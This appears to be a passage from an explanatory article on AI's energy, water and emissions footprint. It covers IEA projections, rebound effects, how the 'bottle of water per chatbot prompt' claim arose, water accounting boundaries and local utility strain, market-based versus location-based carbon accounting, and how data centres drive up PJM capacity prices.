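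The IEA projects that data centres will use a total of about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. Use by AI-focused data centres would triple, from 155 to about 465 TWh. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate of 50%. If the 2025 rate continued for five years, AI-focused data centres alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh. The IEA expects slower growth because gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips are in short supply.

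These shortages also make the forecast for 2030 less uncertain. According to Ritchie, the IEA's high and low scenarios for 2030 lie within about 100 TWh of the central one, because a data centre takes several years to build and companies have already started on much of what will be running by then. The scenarios spread apart after 2030. The projection has been stable so far. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the agency expected about 945 TWh, and growth in 2025 was in line with its projections. However, one year is a short test, and Our World in Data notes that some analysts consider the IEA too cautious about AI.

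### The break-even efficiency gain

A useful number in any such forecast is the efficiency gain that would keep electricity use constant, which equals the factor by which the amount of work grows. Garland and Heneghan estimate that the university would use 287.4 MWh in 2030 if efficiency didn't improve, so with an efficiency gain of *g* the total is 287.4 ÷ *g*. To return to the present 17.3 MWh, *g* must be about 17, and to match the 53.9 MWh of a university that already supports AI use in 2026, it must be 5.3.

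Growth in the number of prompts accounts for only a factor of 3.8 in the 17-fold increase. The number of model calls per prompt also roughly doubles, and the energy used per call rises by a factor of 2.3. Someone who forecast only the growth in prompts would expect a fourfold efficiency gain to reduce electricity use slightly, when use would actually quadruple.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that efficiency gains of 8 to 20 times are possible using techniques that companies have already adopted or soon will. Their optimistic case multiplies a gain of 2 from hardware, 2.5 from the way servers handle requests and 4 from the models themselves. An eightfold gain would put the university's electricity use at 36 MWh, about twice its present level, and a twentyfold gain would put it at 14 MWh, below its present level. Because the range of plausible gains includes the break-even point, we can't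 tell from the model whether the university's use will rise or fall.

The tenfold annual gain that the IEA reports would reach a factor of 17 in about 15 months. If it continued until 2030, the university's AI use would need almost no electricity. That result is a good reason not to use a gain measured on a fixed task in a forecast of this kind. The 2030 scenario would run on the models of 2030, and people will probably ask those models to do things that today's can't.

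### Rebound

The calculation so far treats efficiency and use as independent, but cheaper AI may cause people to use more of it, an effect called rebound. Suppose a company halves the energy per answer and lowers its price to match. If people then ask 50% more questions, electricity use falls to 75% of its old level instead of 50%, and rebound has cancelled half the saving. If they ask more than twice as many, electricity use rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

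Whether that happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If prices follow energy costs, greater efficiency reduces total electricity use when the elasticity is below 1 and increases it when the elasticity is above 1.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply Jevons's argument to AI, warning that more efficient models may not reduce its environmental impact, because cheaper AI can spread into more products and encourage heavier use. In 2025, efficiency improved enormously and electricity use still rose by half, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it. Use also grew because the models got better and because people heard about them from colleagues and friends. Those people might well have started using AI even at the old price, and most of them started for free.

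A stronger case for rebound comes from companies' decisions. Google can put an AI-written paragraph above ordinary search results partly because each one has become cheap to produce. This extra use depends on efficiency, even though users didn't search more in response to a lower price.

The shortage of chips creates another kind of rebound. When its software becomes twice as efficient, a company that can't buy enough chips to serve its customers will use the chips it has to serve more customers or train larger models, and its electricity use will stay about the same. While the shortage lasts, the number of chips that manufacturers can deliver largely determines total electricity use, and efficiency determines how much work companies get out of it. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

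### The record of past forecasts

People who doubt that AI will strain electricity supplies often point to earlier predictions that turned out far too high. Oviedo and colleagues give two examples. Under a 1999 forecast, the internet could use half of all US electricity by 2010, but data centres used about 2% that year. Under one from 2015, data centres would use 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. The IEA's projection for the same year is about an eighth of that. These forecasters extrapolated the growth in use but allowed too little for the fall in energy per use.

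The best evidence for optimism comes from the 2010s. Masanet and colleagues (2020) found that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much work in 2018 as in 2010, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Processors improved, and operators moved work out of small, half-idle server rooms into large sites that kept their machines busy and used less energy for cooling. Cheaper computing surely encouraged more use in those years too, but efficiency gains offset nearly all of the growth.

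That period has ended. The IEA's estimates of data centres' electricity use, as charted by Our World in Data, rise 80% from about 270 TWh in 2020 to 485 TWh in 2025. Some of the earlier savings also can't be repeated. Google's data centres now use only 9% more electricity than the computers inside them, so eliminating that overhead would cut their electricity use by about 8%. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is already above the recent estimates of 600–800 TWh that Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, cite as a sign that the alarm of 2015 was misplaced.

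We can't tell from history or the recent rise whether efficiency will catch up with use again. It would help most if AI companies published the mean energy per use and the number of uses each year, separately for chat, agents, video and the AI built into other services. Outsiders could then see whether the amount of work was growing faster than efficiency, and in which of these categories.

Analysts can use price changes to measure rebound. When a developer cuts the price of one model without changing its quality, analysts can estimate the elasticity of demand from the growth in tokens over the following weeks, after subtracting the tokens of customers who switched from another model. If a 50% price cut regularly more than doubled the tokens people used, that would be strong evidence for Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford's concern about rebound.

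The end of the chip shortage will also test whether demand is keeping up with efficiency. If companies can buy all the chips they want and still keep them busy while each chip does far more work, demand is growing at least as fast as efficiency, and electricity use will keep rising. If chips sit idle or companies cancel orders because they have enough, the next few years could look more like the 2010s.

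## Judging water claims by place and season

A figure for AI's water use can measure withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a river, an aquifer or a public supply, or consumption, which is only the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return. It can count only the water that cools a data centre on site, or also include the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. These choices can change the figure far more than the equivalent choices change a figure for electricity use.

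US power stations withdraw about 43.8 litres for each kWh they generate but consume only about 3.1, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, because most of their cooling water goes back to its source. Data centres withdraw much less per kWh, but they evaporate roughly three-quarters of it. From a single forecast of AI's electricity use, Li and colleagues derive these worldwide totals for 2027, in billions of cubic metres (a cubic metre is 1,000 litres):

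| | Withdrawal | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling on site | 0.11–0.16 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Power stations | 4.10–6.46 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Total | 4.2–6.6 | 0.38–0.60 |

The largest total is nearly fifty times the water that data centres themselves would evaporate. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives AI's "water footprint" as 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres without mentioning that this is withdrawal. Li and colleagues use "water footprint" to mean consumption unless they specify otherwise. None of these totals includes the water used to make chips, for which there is little public data.

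### How the bottle claim grew

The claim that a chatbot drinks a bottle of water began with the same paper, whose corresponding author is Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. It estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, consumes 500 mL for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. Each response was 150 to 300 words long, to a prompt of up to 800 words, and the researchers assumed that it took 4 Wh of server energy. For an average Microsoft data centre in the United States, the calculation is:

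- on site: 4 Wh × 0.55 litres per kWh = 2.2 mL
- at power stations: 4 Wh × 1.17 (the site's overhead) × 3.14 litres per kWh = 14.7 mL

That makes 16.9 mL per response, or about 30 responses to a bottle. Power stations consume 87% of the water. The result varies with location, from about 10 responses per bottle in Washington State to 70 in Ireland. In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley objects to the Washington figure because it includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, which would happen even if nobody used a chatbot. He calculates that excluding this evaporation lowers the Washington figure from 47.5 mL per response to about 5.5 mL.

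In September 2024 the *Washington Post* published a new estimate by Ren that GPT-4 uses 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email. The bottle-per-email figure comes from this separate estimate, not just from a garbling of the earlier result. The new estimate assumed that the email took 140 Wh, 35 times the energy of a GPT-3 response. At the US rates above, 140 Wh corresponds to about 517 mL, of which only about 77 mL would evaporate at the data centre.

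The energy assumption was far too high. Masley points out that GPT-4 ran on servers drawing about 10 kilowatts, so at 140 Wh one short email would occupy a whole server for 50 seconds, but a server handles many prompts at once. He suspects that Ren scaled up from a smaller model by total parameter count, although GPT-4 probably used only a fraction of its parameters for each token. In Sentient Media's *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use*, Ren instead said that the energy figure came from EcoLogits, a group that estimates the footprint of AI services, and that the estimate "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". EcoLogits now estimates that an email uses about 6 mL of water, so one bottle would cover about 80 emails.

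The claim became less accurate as people repeated it. Two days after the *Post* article, *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) attributed the 519 mL to the GPT-3 paper, which gives an average of 17 mL. Other people dropped the 100 words and the model's name, until the claim became a bottle for every prompt. Masley says many of them assumed that all the water went into the data centre.

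### Why Google's figure is so much smaller

Google's figure of 0.26 mL of water per median prompt covers only on-site consumption. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the machines' energy use, about 0.22 Wh excluding building overhead, by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average for Google's data centres. Altman gives 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 mL, for ChatGPT but doesn't say what that includes. Dividing it by his energy figure of 0.34 Wh gives 0.95 litres per kWh, which is plausible for cooling alone but too low to include the water used by typical US power stations.

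The table compares the four estimates using the same boundary. For Google and OpenAI, the power-station column shows their published energy figures multiplied by the US average of 3.14 litres per kWh.

| One use | On site (mL) | Power stations (mL) | Total (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 response, Li and colleagues | 2.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4 email, Ren for the *Post* | 77 | 440 | 519 |
| Median Gemini prompt, Elsworth and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
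| Average ChatGPT query, Altman | 0.32 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The choice of boundary therefore explains a factor of about four. The GPT-3 figure is 65 times Google's published one, and the remaining factor of 17 comes mostly from energy use, 4 Wh against 0.24 Wh. The email figure is 2,000 times Google's, and the boundary again explains only a factor of about four. Elsworth and colleagues describe their result as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 and 50 mL, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The 50 mL includes water used by power stations, and the 45 mL comes from a life cycle assessment by Mistral. Using the same boundary would narrow the gap, but not enough to support the claim that an email uses a bottle of water.

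A bottle of water is about right, though, for a task delegated to a coding agent. Hausfather estimates that such a task uses 150 Wh, which at the same rates as for Google comes to about 160 mL of water on site and 470 mL at power stations.

Each of these per-use figures is an energy figure multiplied by an average. Google used a yearly average across its data centres to remove differences between sites and seasons, but a town deciding about a data centre needs to know those differences.

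### National and global totals

Large US data centres withdrew 68 to 79 million gallons of water a day for cooling in 2024 (a US gallon is 3.8 litres), according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the 35.4 billion gallons that public water systems withdraw daily. Their share of consumption is higher, at about 1.3%, because homes and offices return most of their water through the drains. If data centres keep using as much water per kWh as in 2024, Han and colleagues project that they will account for 0.6–1.1% of public withdrawals and 4–7% of public consumption in 2030. Steady efficiency gains could halve both shares.

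In a post that Willison quotes, Masley estimates that US data centres used 200–250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the freshwater the country consumes. His estimate is about three times that of Han and colleagues, probably because it includes water used at power stations.

World totals are rougher. In Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*, Mytton said that data centres account for 0.1–0.2% of global water use. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* gives a Greenpeace estimate that they consumed 239 billion litres in 2024. But *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, a review by Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), cites 312 to 765 billion litres for AI alone in 2025. AI can't use more water than all data centres combined, and one year's growth is too small to explain the difference, so these estimates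 must count different things. Measurements are also scarce. Ren told the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing that many data centres don't even have a water meter.

Even a perfectly accurate national total for water use would be a poor measure of harm. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the US West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's water footprint when that footprint is weighted by local scarcity.

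### The river and the pipes

Whether a data centre's water use harms anyone depends on how much water the basin can spare in a drought and how much the local utility can treat and deliver on its busiest day. Akinade and colleagues cite a calculation that withdrawing 14 million litres a day would equal 0.05% of the drought flow available for such uses on the Missouri River, but 104% on Arizona's Salt River.

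A data centre can strain a city's water supply even where water is plentiful. At The Dalles, Oregon, even a large data centre would have almost no effect on the river. But Google's water demand there more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2024, reaching about a third of the city's supply, and the city is planning to enlarge a reservoir.

Utilities must build for the day of highest demand, so annual figures can mislead them badly. Han and colleagues compare users by their peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average. It is 1.5 to 2.5 for ordinary users of public water, and they estimate 3 to 10 for data centres. The highest factors are often found at sites that use little water over the year, because they cool with outside air and evaporate water only in hot weather. One planned Microsoft site in Wisconsin would use about 23,000 gallons a day on average, as much as 77 homes,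 but the capacity requested from the utility was 700,000 gallons a day, the average use of 2,300 homes.

Akinade and colleagues combine these quantities into an index of the burden on a utility:

burden = (*W* ÷ *K*) × *r* × *PF*

*W* is the site's average daily withdrawal, *K* is the most the utility can deliver in a day, *r* is the fraction of the water that evaporates, and *PF* is the peaking factor. Across ten US sites, the result ranges from 0.2% at Henderson, Nevada, which belongs to a huge regional system, to 134% at Lebanon, Indiana, where Meta is building a campus.

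The 134% figure for Lebanon compares future demand with the utility's present capacity. Its inputs imply a peak withdrawal of 30.3 million litres a day, equal to the 8 million gallons a day that the campus is due to receive at full size in 2031. Against the 25 million gallons a day of new supply planned for the district, the index falls to 25%. The index also leaves out the water that a site returns as waste, although the pipes have to deliver that too. For six of the ten sites, the peaking factor is a default value because the operators haven't disclosed one.

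By adding up peak demands across the country, Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity between 2024 and 2030, or 227 to 604 million if they cut their water use per kWh by 10% a year. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. But data centres will draw far less than this new capacity on most days, and those in different regions won't all peak on the same day. The total is better suited to estimating the cost of new pipes and treatment plants, which Han and colleagues put at $7–58 billion without the efficiency gains. Ren co-wrote both this paper and the one by Akinade and colleagues, which takes several peaking factors from it, so the two are not independent evidence.

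### 463 million gallons in central Texas

In July 2025, headlines reported that data centres in central Texas had used 463 million gallons of water while residents were asked to take shorter showers. Transformer notes that the figure covers all of 2023 and 2024. That is about 633,000 gallons a day, equal to about 0.03% of the 2.3 billion gallons Texas homes use daily.

That corrects the impression of a vast amount, but it compares data centres in one part of the state with homes in all of it. The regional figure is also a poor guide to water use by data centres statewide. According to Akinade and colleagues' data, Google's campus at Midlothian, near Dallas, withdrew about 605,000 gallons a day in 2024, nearly as much as the average for the whole of central Texas. Transformer itself cites an estimate of 130 million gallons a day for Texas data centres in 2025, which would be nearly 6% of what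 the state's homes use.

For the residents, the useful comparison would be with the same utility's other customers on the hottest days. At 300 gallons per household, 633,000 gallons is the daily use of about 2,100 homes. The peaking factors of 2.5 to 4.5 that the two papers use where they lack better data would raise that figure to 1.6 to 2.9 million gallons on the worst day. In a federal survey from 2006, the latest of its kind, the average water system serving more than 500,000 people had 9.4 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity, probably enough to absorb the whole amount. The average system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million, which would not be enough.

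To finish the calculation, a resident would need to know which utilities supply the data centres, how much water each one delivered to them on its peak day and how much capacity it had left. The resident would also need to know how much of that water was drinkable, because using recycled wastewater doesn't reduce the supply for showers in the same way.

### A real shortage and a mistaken one

In Newton County, Georgia, the local comparison revealed a water shortage that a national share of 0.2% would not have shown. In 2025 the county couldn't meet a request for about 6 million gallons a day for a proposed data centre, because its system didn't have that much to spare. A representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". Han and colleagues report that water rates there could rise by 33% over two years to pay for expansion, compared with about 2% in a typical year.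 Other growth in the county contributes to that increase, and the shortage was one of capacity, so no taps ran dry.

In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, much of the alarm came from a unit error. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a proposed Google data centre could need more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population. Hao (2025) explained in a correction that a government document had labelled its figures for residents' use as litres when they were cubic metres, so the comparison was about a thousand times too high (Undark, 2025). Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the data centre at about 0.22 times the city's use and 3% of the municipal system that supplies it.

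The Heinrich Böll Foundation's article appears to contain the same error, since it equates the data centre's 7.6 million litres a day with the community's use in a year. Divided among the 88,000 residents, that yearly total gives each of them about a quarter of a litre a day, less than a person needs to drink. Still, a single site that uses a fifth as much water as a city adds substantial demand in a country prone to drought, and residents had good reason to ask about it.

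### Cooling with less water takes more electricity

A data centre can avoid nearly all on-site water use by cooling with dry air, but the fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling. One technology company told Louisiana officials that evaporative cooling would cut its electricity demand by 25–35% at the summer peak, when the grid is under the most strain. The difference is smaller over a whole year. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada data centres with the same owner and find that the one relying mainly on dry cooling uses 6–10% more electricity per unit of computing.

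Judging by the volumes involved, dry cooling probably eliminates most of the water burden, although Akinade and colleagues argue that it only moves the burden to power stations. In Nevada, dry cooling uses about 0.07–0.11 kWh of extra electricity for each kWh of computing. Generating that electricity consumes 0.2–0.35 litres of water at the US average rate. For the same kWh of computing, evaporative cooling consumes 1.15 litres at Google's average rate, and conventional cooling towers consume 2 to 4. The saving could nearly vanish on a grid like Washington State's, where Li and colleagues count 9.5 litres per kWh of electricity, but most of that is reservoir evaporation, which Masley objects to counting.

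The more serious drawback of cooling without evaporation is the extra electricity itself, especially on hot afternoons. A dry region with spare generating capacity may do well to accept this, and southern Nevada has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. Where water is plentiful and the grid is short of power, evaporation may be the better choice. Some sites can get much of the benefit of both methods by combining them. In a two-year trial at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a hybrid system cut on-site water use from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kWh without using more energy. But a town limited by the capacity of its pipes needs to know how much water such a system draws on the hottest day, which an annual average doesn't show.

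## Working out effects on emissions and electricity bills

The emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on how power companies generate it:

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of electricity, usually measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh. This unit counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. A coal plant emits roughly 1,000 g per kWh and an efficient gas plant about 400 g, while wind, solar and nuclear plants emit almost nothing as they run.

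The emissions from training a model depend heavily on the grid that supplies the electricity. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reproduces estimates for GPT-3 and for BLOOM, an open model trained in France. Training GPT-3 took three times as much electricity as training BLOOM but caused about 18 times the emissions (552 tonnes against 30), because GPT-3's grid emitted 429 g per kWh and BLOOM's only 57 g.

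### Two carbon figures for one prompt

Google's median Gemini prompt causes 0.03 g of emissions, according to Elsworth and colleagues, after accounting for the clean electricity Google has bought. The paper also gives the average carbon intensity of the grids where Google has data centres, so readers can redo the calculation without those purchases.

| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
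| Carbon intensity in 2024 (g per kWh) | 94 | 345 |
| Emissions from 0.24 Wh of electricity (g) | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| Hardware manufacture and other sources (g) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total per median prompt (g) | 0.033 | 0.093 |

The location-based method uses the average intensity of the local grid. The market-based method credits a company for clean power it has contracted to buy, even if that power is generated hundreds of miles from the data centre or mostly at other hours. For Google in 2024, the credit lowered the intensity by 251 g per kWh.

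In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton considers market-based accounting reasonable for an average over a worldwide fleet, but would also like the location-based value because it better reflects local effects. A harsher critic, quoted by Computer Weekly, said that Google's reported 12% fall in emissions from data-centre energy depended on clean power bought elsewhere, and that this obscured the real emissions.

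The same arithmetic works for heavier uses. A 150 Wh agent task would cause about 14 g of emissions at Google's market-based intensity and 52 g at its location-based one. The 17.3 MWh a year for the model university in Garland and Heneghan's study would cause about 6 tonnes at 345 g per kWh. The average person causes 4.7 tonnes a year, according to Rottenberg and colleagues.

These figures are based on Google's grids, and other companies' may be dirtier. Masley cites a finding by *MIT Technology Review* that data centres' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive than average. Mistral's published figure of 1.14 g for a 400-token response is also far above Google's, but it comes from a life cycle assessment with a wider boundary. Without an energy figure, nobody can separate the effect of the boundary from that of the grid.

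### The same choice in a company's total

The accounting method can change a whole company's emissions figure by millions of tonnes. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* covers the 2025 figures for Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet's purchased electricity and heat caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one.

The gap is almost entirely in North America, where counting Alphabet's purchases lowers the emissions figure from 11.7 Mt to 0.8 Mt. In Asia-Pacific, the figure falls only from 2.2 Mt to 1.9 Mt. Google's data centres there run on as little as 13% carbon-free energy, according to S&P Global (2026), partly because Singapore, Taiwan and Japan have little land for wind and solar farms. Alphabet reports that it procured 100% of its electricity from renewable sources. It calculates this from worldwide annual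 totals, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortage in another.

Ernst & Young also warn of double counting. For a market-based figure to be accurate, the average that everyone else uses must exclude clean power that one customer has already claimed. Comprehensive data for this exist only in Europe, so elsewhere two customers may count the same wind farm.

Google's electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025, but the company's operational emissions fell by 2%, according to S&P Global. Trellis reports that Google's total emissions still rose by 18%, mainly because of computing hardware, steel, concrete and other supplies for new data centres. Alphabet's supply chain now accounts for 15.9 Mt of the company's emissions, which total 18.8 Mt by the market-based method and about 31 Mt by the location-based one.

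The supply chain therefore causes about 85% of the market-based total, while hardware and other sources cause only 30% of the emissions in the per-prompt figure. One reason is that the per-prompt figure spreads the emissions from making a server over its working life, whereas a company's annual accounts include all of them in the year of purchase. The per-prompt figure also covers only AI machines, while the accounts include buildings, consumer devices and business travel. Neither figure is wrong, but a company in the middle of a construction boom will look much worse in its accounts than in its per-prompt figures.

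### Average and marginal emissions

Both of Google's carbon intensities are averages. An average factor is a grid's emissions divided by the electricity it supplies, while a marginal factor is the emissions per kilowatt-hour from whichever plants respond when demand changes. Suppose a grid gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear, wind and solar plants and 40% from gas at 400 g per kWh. The average is 160 g per kWh. If the nuclear, wind and solar plants are already producing all they can, an extra kilowatt-hour comes from gas and adds 400 g of emissions. On a windy night when the operator is switching off wind turbines for lack of demand, an extra kilowatt-hour adds almost no emissions.

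An attributional life cycle assessment divides existing emissions among the grid's customers, so it uses average factors. A consequential assessment estimates how a decision changes emissions, so it uses marginal factors. Only the attributional shares add up to the grid's total emissions. If every customer of the invented grid multiplied its use by the marginal factor of 400 g, the sum would be two and a half times what the grid emits.

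The marginal factor depends on the size and duration of the change. The table compares the attributional result, at 345 g per kWh, with some possible consequences, which are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Extra demand | Attributional share | Possible consequence | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 0.24 Wh | 0.08 g | A gas plant burns slightly more fuel | 0.10 g |
| A 100-megawatt data centre, 0.88 TWh a year | 0.30 Mt a year | The developer builds a gas plant on site | 0.35 Mt a year |
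| The same data centre | 0.30 Mt a year | A coal plant stays open to supply it | 0.88 Mt a year |
| The same data centre | 0.30 Mt a year | The developer adds enough clean power and storage to supply it | Close to zero |
| A decade of growth, reaching 500 TWh a year | 170 Mt a year | Utilities build half gas and half clean power | 100 Mt a year |

A single prompt doesn't change which power stations exist, so its effect depends on which of them produces slightly more electricity in that hour. A data centre uses enough electricity to affect which plants companies build or close. Over a decade, utilities have time to change the mix of plants, so today's mix is a poor guide to what will supply the growth in demand.

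Clean-power contracts matter in a consequential assessment only if they lead to plants that nobody would otherwise have built. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. If those contracts financed extra wind and solar farms, the low market-based figure is close to the real effect of Google's demand. But Joshi argues that new renewable plants in the United States are serving new demand instead of replacing coal and gas. If utilities would have built the same plants without the data centres, the location-based figure is closer to the real effect and may be too low. Market-based accounting gives the same figure in both cases because it counts the contract either way.

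### On-site gas and delayed retirements

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. About a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. To keep running when a turbine fails, these sites need 30–70% more generating capacity than they use.

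Suppose that the IEA's range describes capacity and that developers build 50% more than they use. The plants would then serve a constant demand of 10–18 GW and emit roughly 35–63 Mt a year at 400 g per kWh. Less efficient turbines would emit more. For such a site, an analyst should use the plant's own emissions rather than the grid's average intensity.

A coal plant that stays open emits more per year than a new gas plant, but it may add less in total if it closes sooner. In the table's example, closing the coal plant three years late adds about 2.6 Mt, assuming clean power then replaces it, while a gas plant that runs for 30 years adds 10.5 Mt. Annual figures leave out this difference, so judging a proposal also depends on how long the plant is likely to run.

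Evidence that an old power plant's retirement was delayed is harder to interpret than evidence that a new plant was built, because it requires knowing when the old plant would otherwise have closed. Joshi blames data centres for prolonging American coal and gas generation, and points to three gas plants being built for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. Coal plants are still closing in the territory of PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator. Coal capacity there fell by 2,941 megawatts between PJM's last two auctions, mainly through retirements and conversions to gas, according to PJM (2026). Joshi could still be right, since more coal plants might have closed if demand had been flat.

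### Worldwide emissions from data centres

The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 Mt in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. That implies about 175 Mt today, or 360 g for each of the 485 billion kWh that data centres used in 2025. If the electricity used by AI-focused data centres is equally carbon-intensive, they cause about 55 Mt. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030 and keep growing, so emissions can only double by 2035 if each kilowatt-hour becomes cleaner.

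According to Rottenberg and colleagues, the agency's 2025 report projected that emissions would reach 320 Mt by 2030, or about 1% of all carbon dioxide emissions. These projections cover electricity but not making the chips or constructing the buildings, which now cause a large part of Google's emissions.

Company totals include those sources, but also everything else the company does. Google's emissions have risen by more than 80% since 2019, according to Trellis. Rottenberg and colleagues report that Microsoft's rose by 23% between 2020 and 2024.

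### Emissions that AI could prevent

AI would reduce emissions overall if it prevented more emissions elsewhere than its data centres added. The most widely cited estimate comes from the IEA's 2025 report. As Masley quotes it, wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035, four times what data centres would emit in the agency's central case. He concludes that AI would cut net emissions by about 1,100 Mt a year, though he is much less sure of this than he is that individual prompts are harmless.

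Masley's subtraction assumes wide adoption of AI but only central growth in data centres. In the IEA's high-growth case, data centres would emit about 470 Mt, which lowers the net reduction to about 930 Mt. The 1,400 Mt is more uncertain, because it is the reduction that wide adoption could achieve, and the IEA doesn't predict that this reduction will happen. In its 2026 report, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies and governments overcome barriers such as a lack of digital skills, scattered data and equipment without network connections. It also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%, which might cancel the whole saving.

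Masley also offers a break-even test. Emissions of 320 Mt would be about 0.86% of the current world total, so data centres would offset their own emissions if everything people do with them cut the world total by 1%. This test compares the present world with one that has no internet. A government deciding whether to allow more data centres needs to know what emissions the additional ones would prevent, and route planning and smart thermostats already work without those additions. Even if existing software has cut emissions a great deal, that is weak evidence about the effect of another billion chatbot answers.

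Google claims that nine of its products enabled emissions reductions of 41 Mt in 2025, more than the company's own emissions by either accounting method. They include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, tools for planning solar panels, and Waymo's driverless cars. Such estimates depend on what people would have done without the product, which nobody observes. They can also leave out products that increase emissions, or count only the reductions from a product that both raises and lowers them. For example, Masley cites a University of Michigan report that found automated-driving systems could raise a vehicle's energy use and emissions by 3–20%, because of their weight, drag and power consumption.

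A company's 41 Mt of prevented emissions shouldn't be subtracted from its reported total, because the prevented emissions are a consequential estimate and the total is an attributional one. Rottenberg and colleagues note that researchers still lack a standard method for weighing direct against indirect effects. A fair comparison would estimate the emissions that the same decision prevents and causes. For instance, it could compare emissions from buildings that adopt an AI heating controller with those from similar buildings that don't, then subtract the controller's computing emissions from the savings.

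### How new demand raises everyone's price

At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for a short chatbot answer costs about 0.003 cents, and a 150 Wh agent task costs 1.5 cents. Neither figure includes the effect of data centres on the price other customers pay.

Much of that effect comes through capacity markets. Besides buying electricity, some grid operators pay power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, normally holds its auction three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts offers, starting with the cheapest. Every plant it accepts receives the same price, which depends on the most expensive capacity needed.

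Suppose customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt a day, for a total of $10 million a day. New data centres add 5,000 megawatts of demand, and because few plants are left to offer more capacity, the price rises to $200. The total is now $21 million a day. The data centres pay $1 million of it and the existing customers pay $20 million, twice as much as before for the same capacity. The new demand is less than 5% of the total but has more than doubled the total cost.

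High prices would normally encourage companies to build power plants until prices fell. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains why this isn't happening. Permits and sites are hard to get, gas turbines are scarce and expensive, and the auction guarantees a price for only one year. Investors also don't know how many data centres will arrive or how PJM will change its rules. In the July 2026 auction, only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts PJM bought came from new plants and upgrades.

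### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 a year later. It has since stayed near a temporary price cap, most recently at $325. The July 2026 auction totalled $16.4 billion. Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of that to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). He attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total from four auctions to data centres.

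The same $6.3 billion has appeared as two different percentages. It is 38% of the auction's total, but Carrier Management (2026) reported that data centres had increased supply costs by more than 60%, because $6.3 billion is 62% of the remaining $10.1 billion. Data centre load made up a much smaller share, 9%, of PJM's total wholesale costs for 2026 up to August, according to the monitor's figure in Howland (2026). Those total costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion. Wholesale costs include electricity and transmission as well as capacity, and a household's bill also includes the cost of local wires, so the 60% figure is not the increase in an electricity bill.

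A home that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity would pay roughly $32 a year at $28.92 per megawatt-day and $356 at $325, an increase of $27 a month. If data centres caused 38% of the latest cost, their share would be at most $11 a month. The true amount is lower, because some of the $6.3 billion pays for capacity that the data centres themselves use. Many customers also pay less than the auction price because their suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts. In New Jersey, where customers are fully exposed to PJM's markets, average bills rose by 17–20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute the rise partly to capacity prices.

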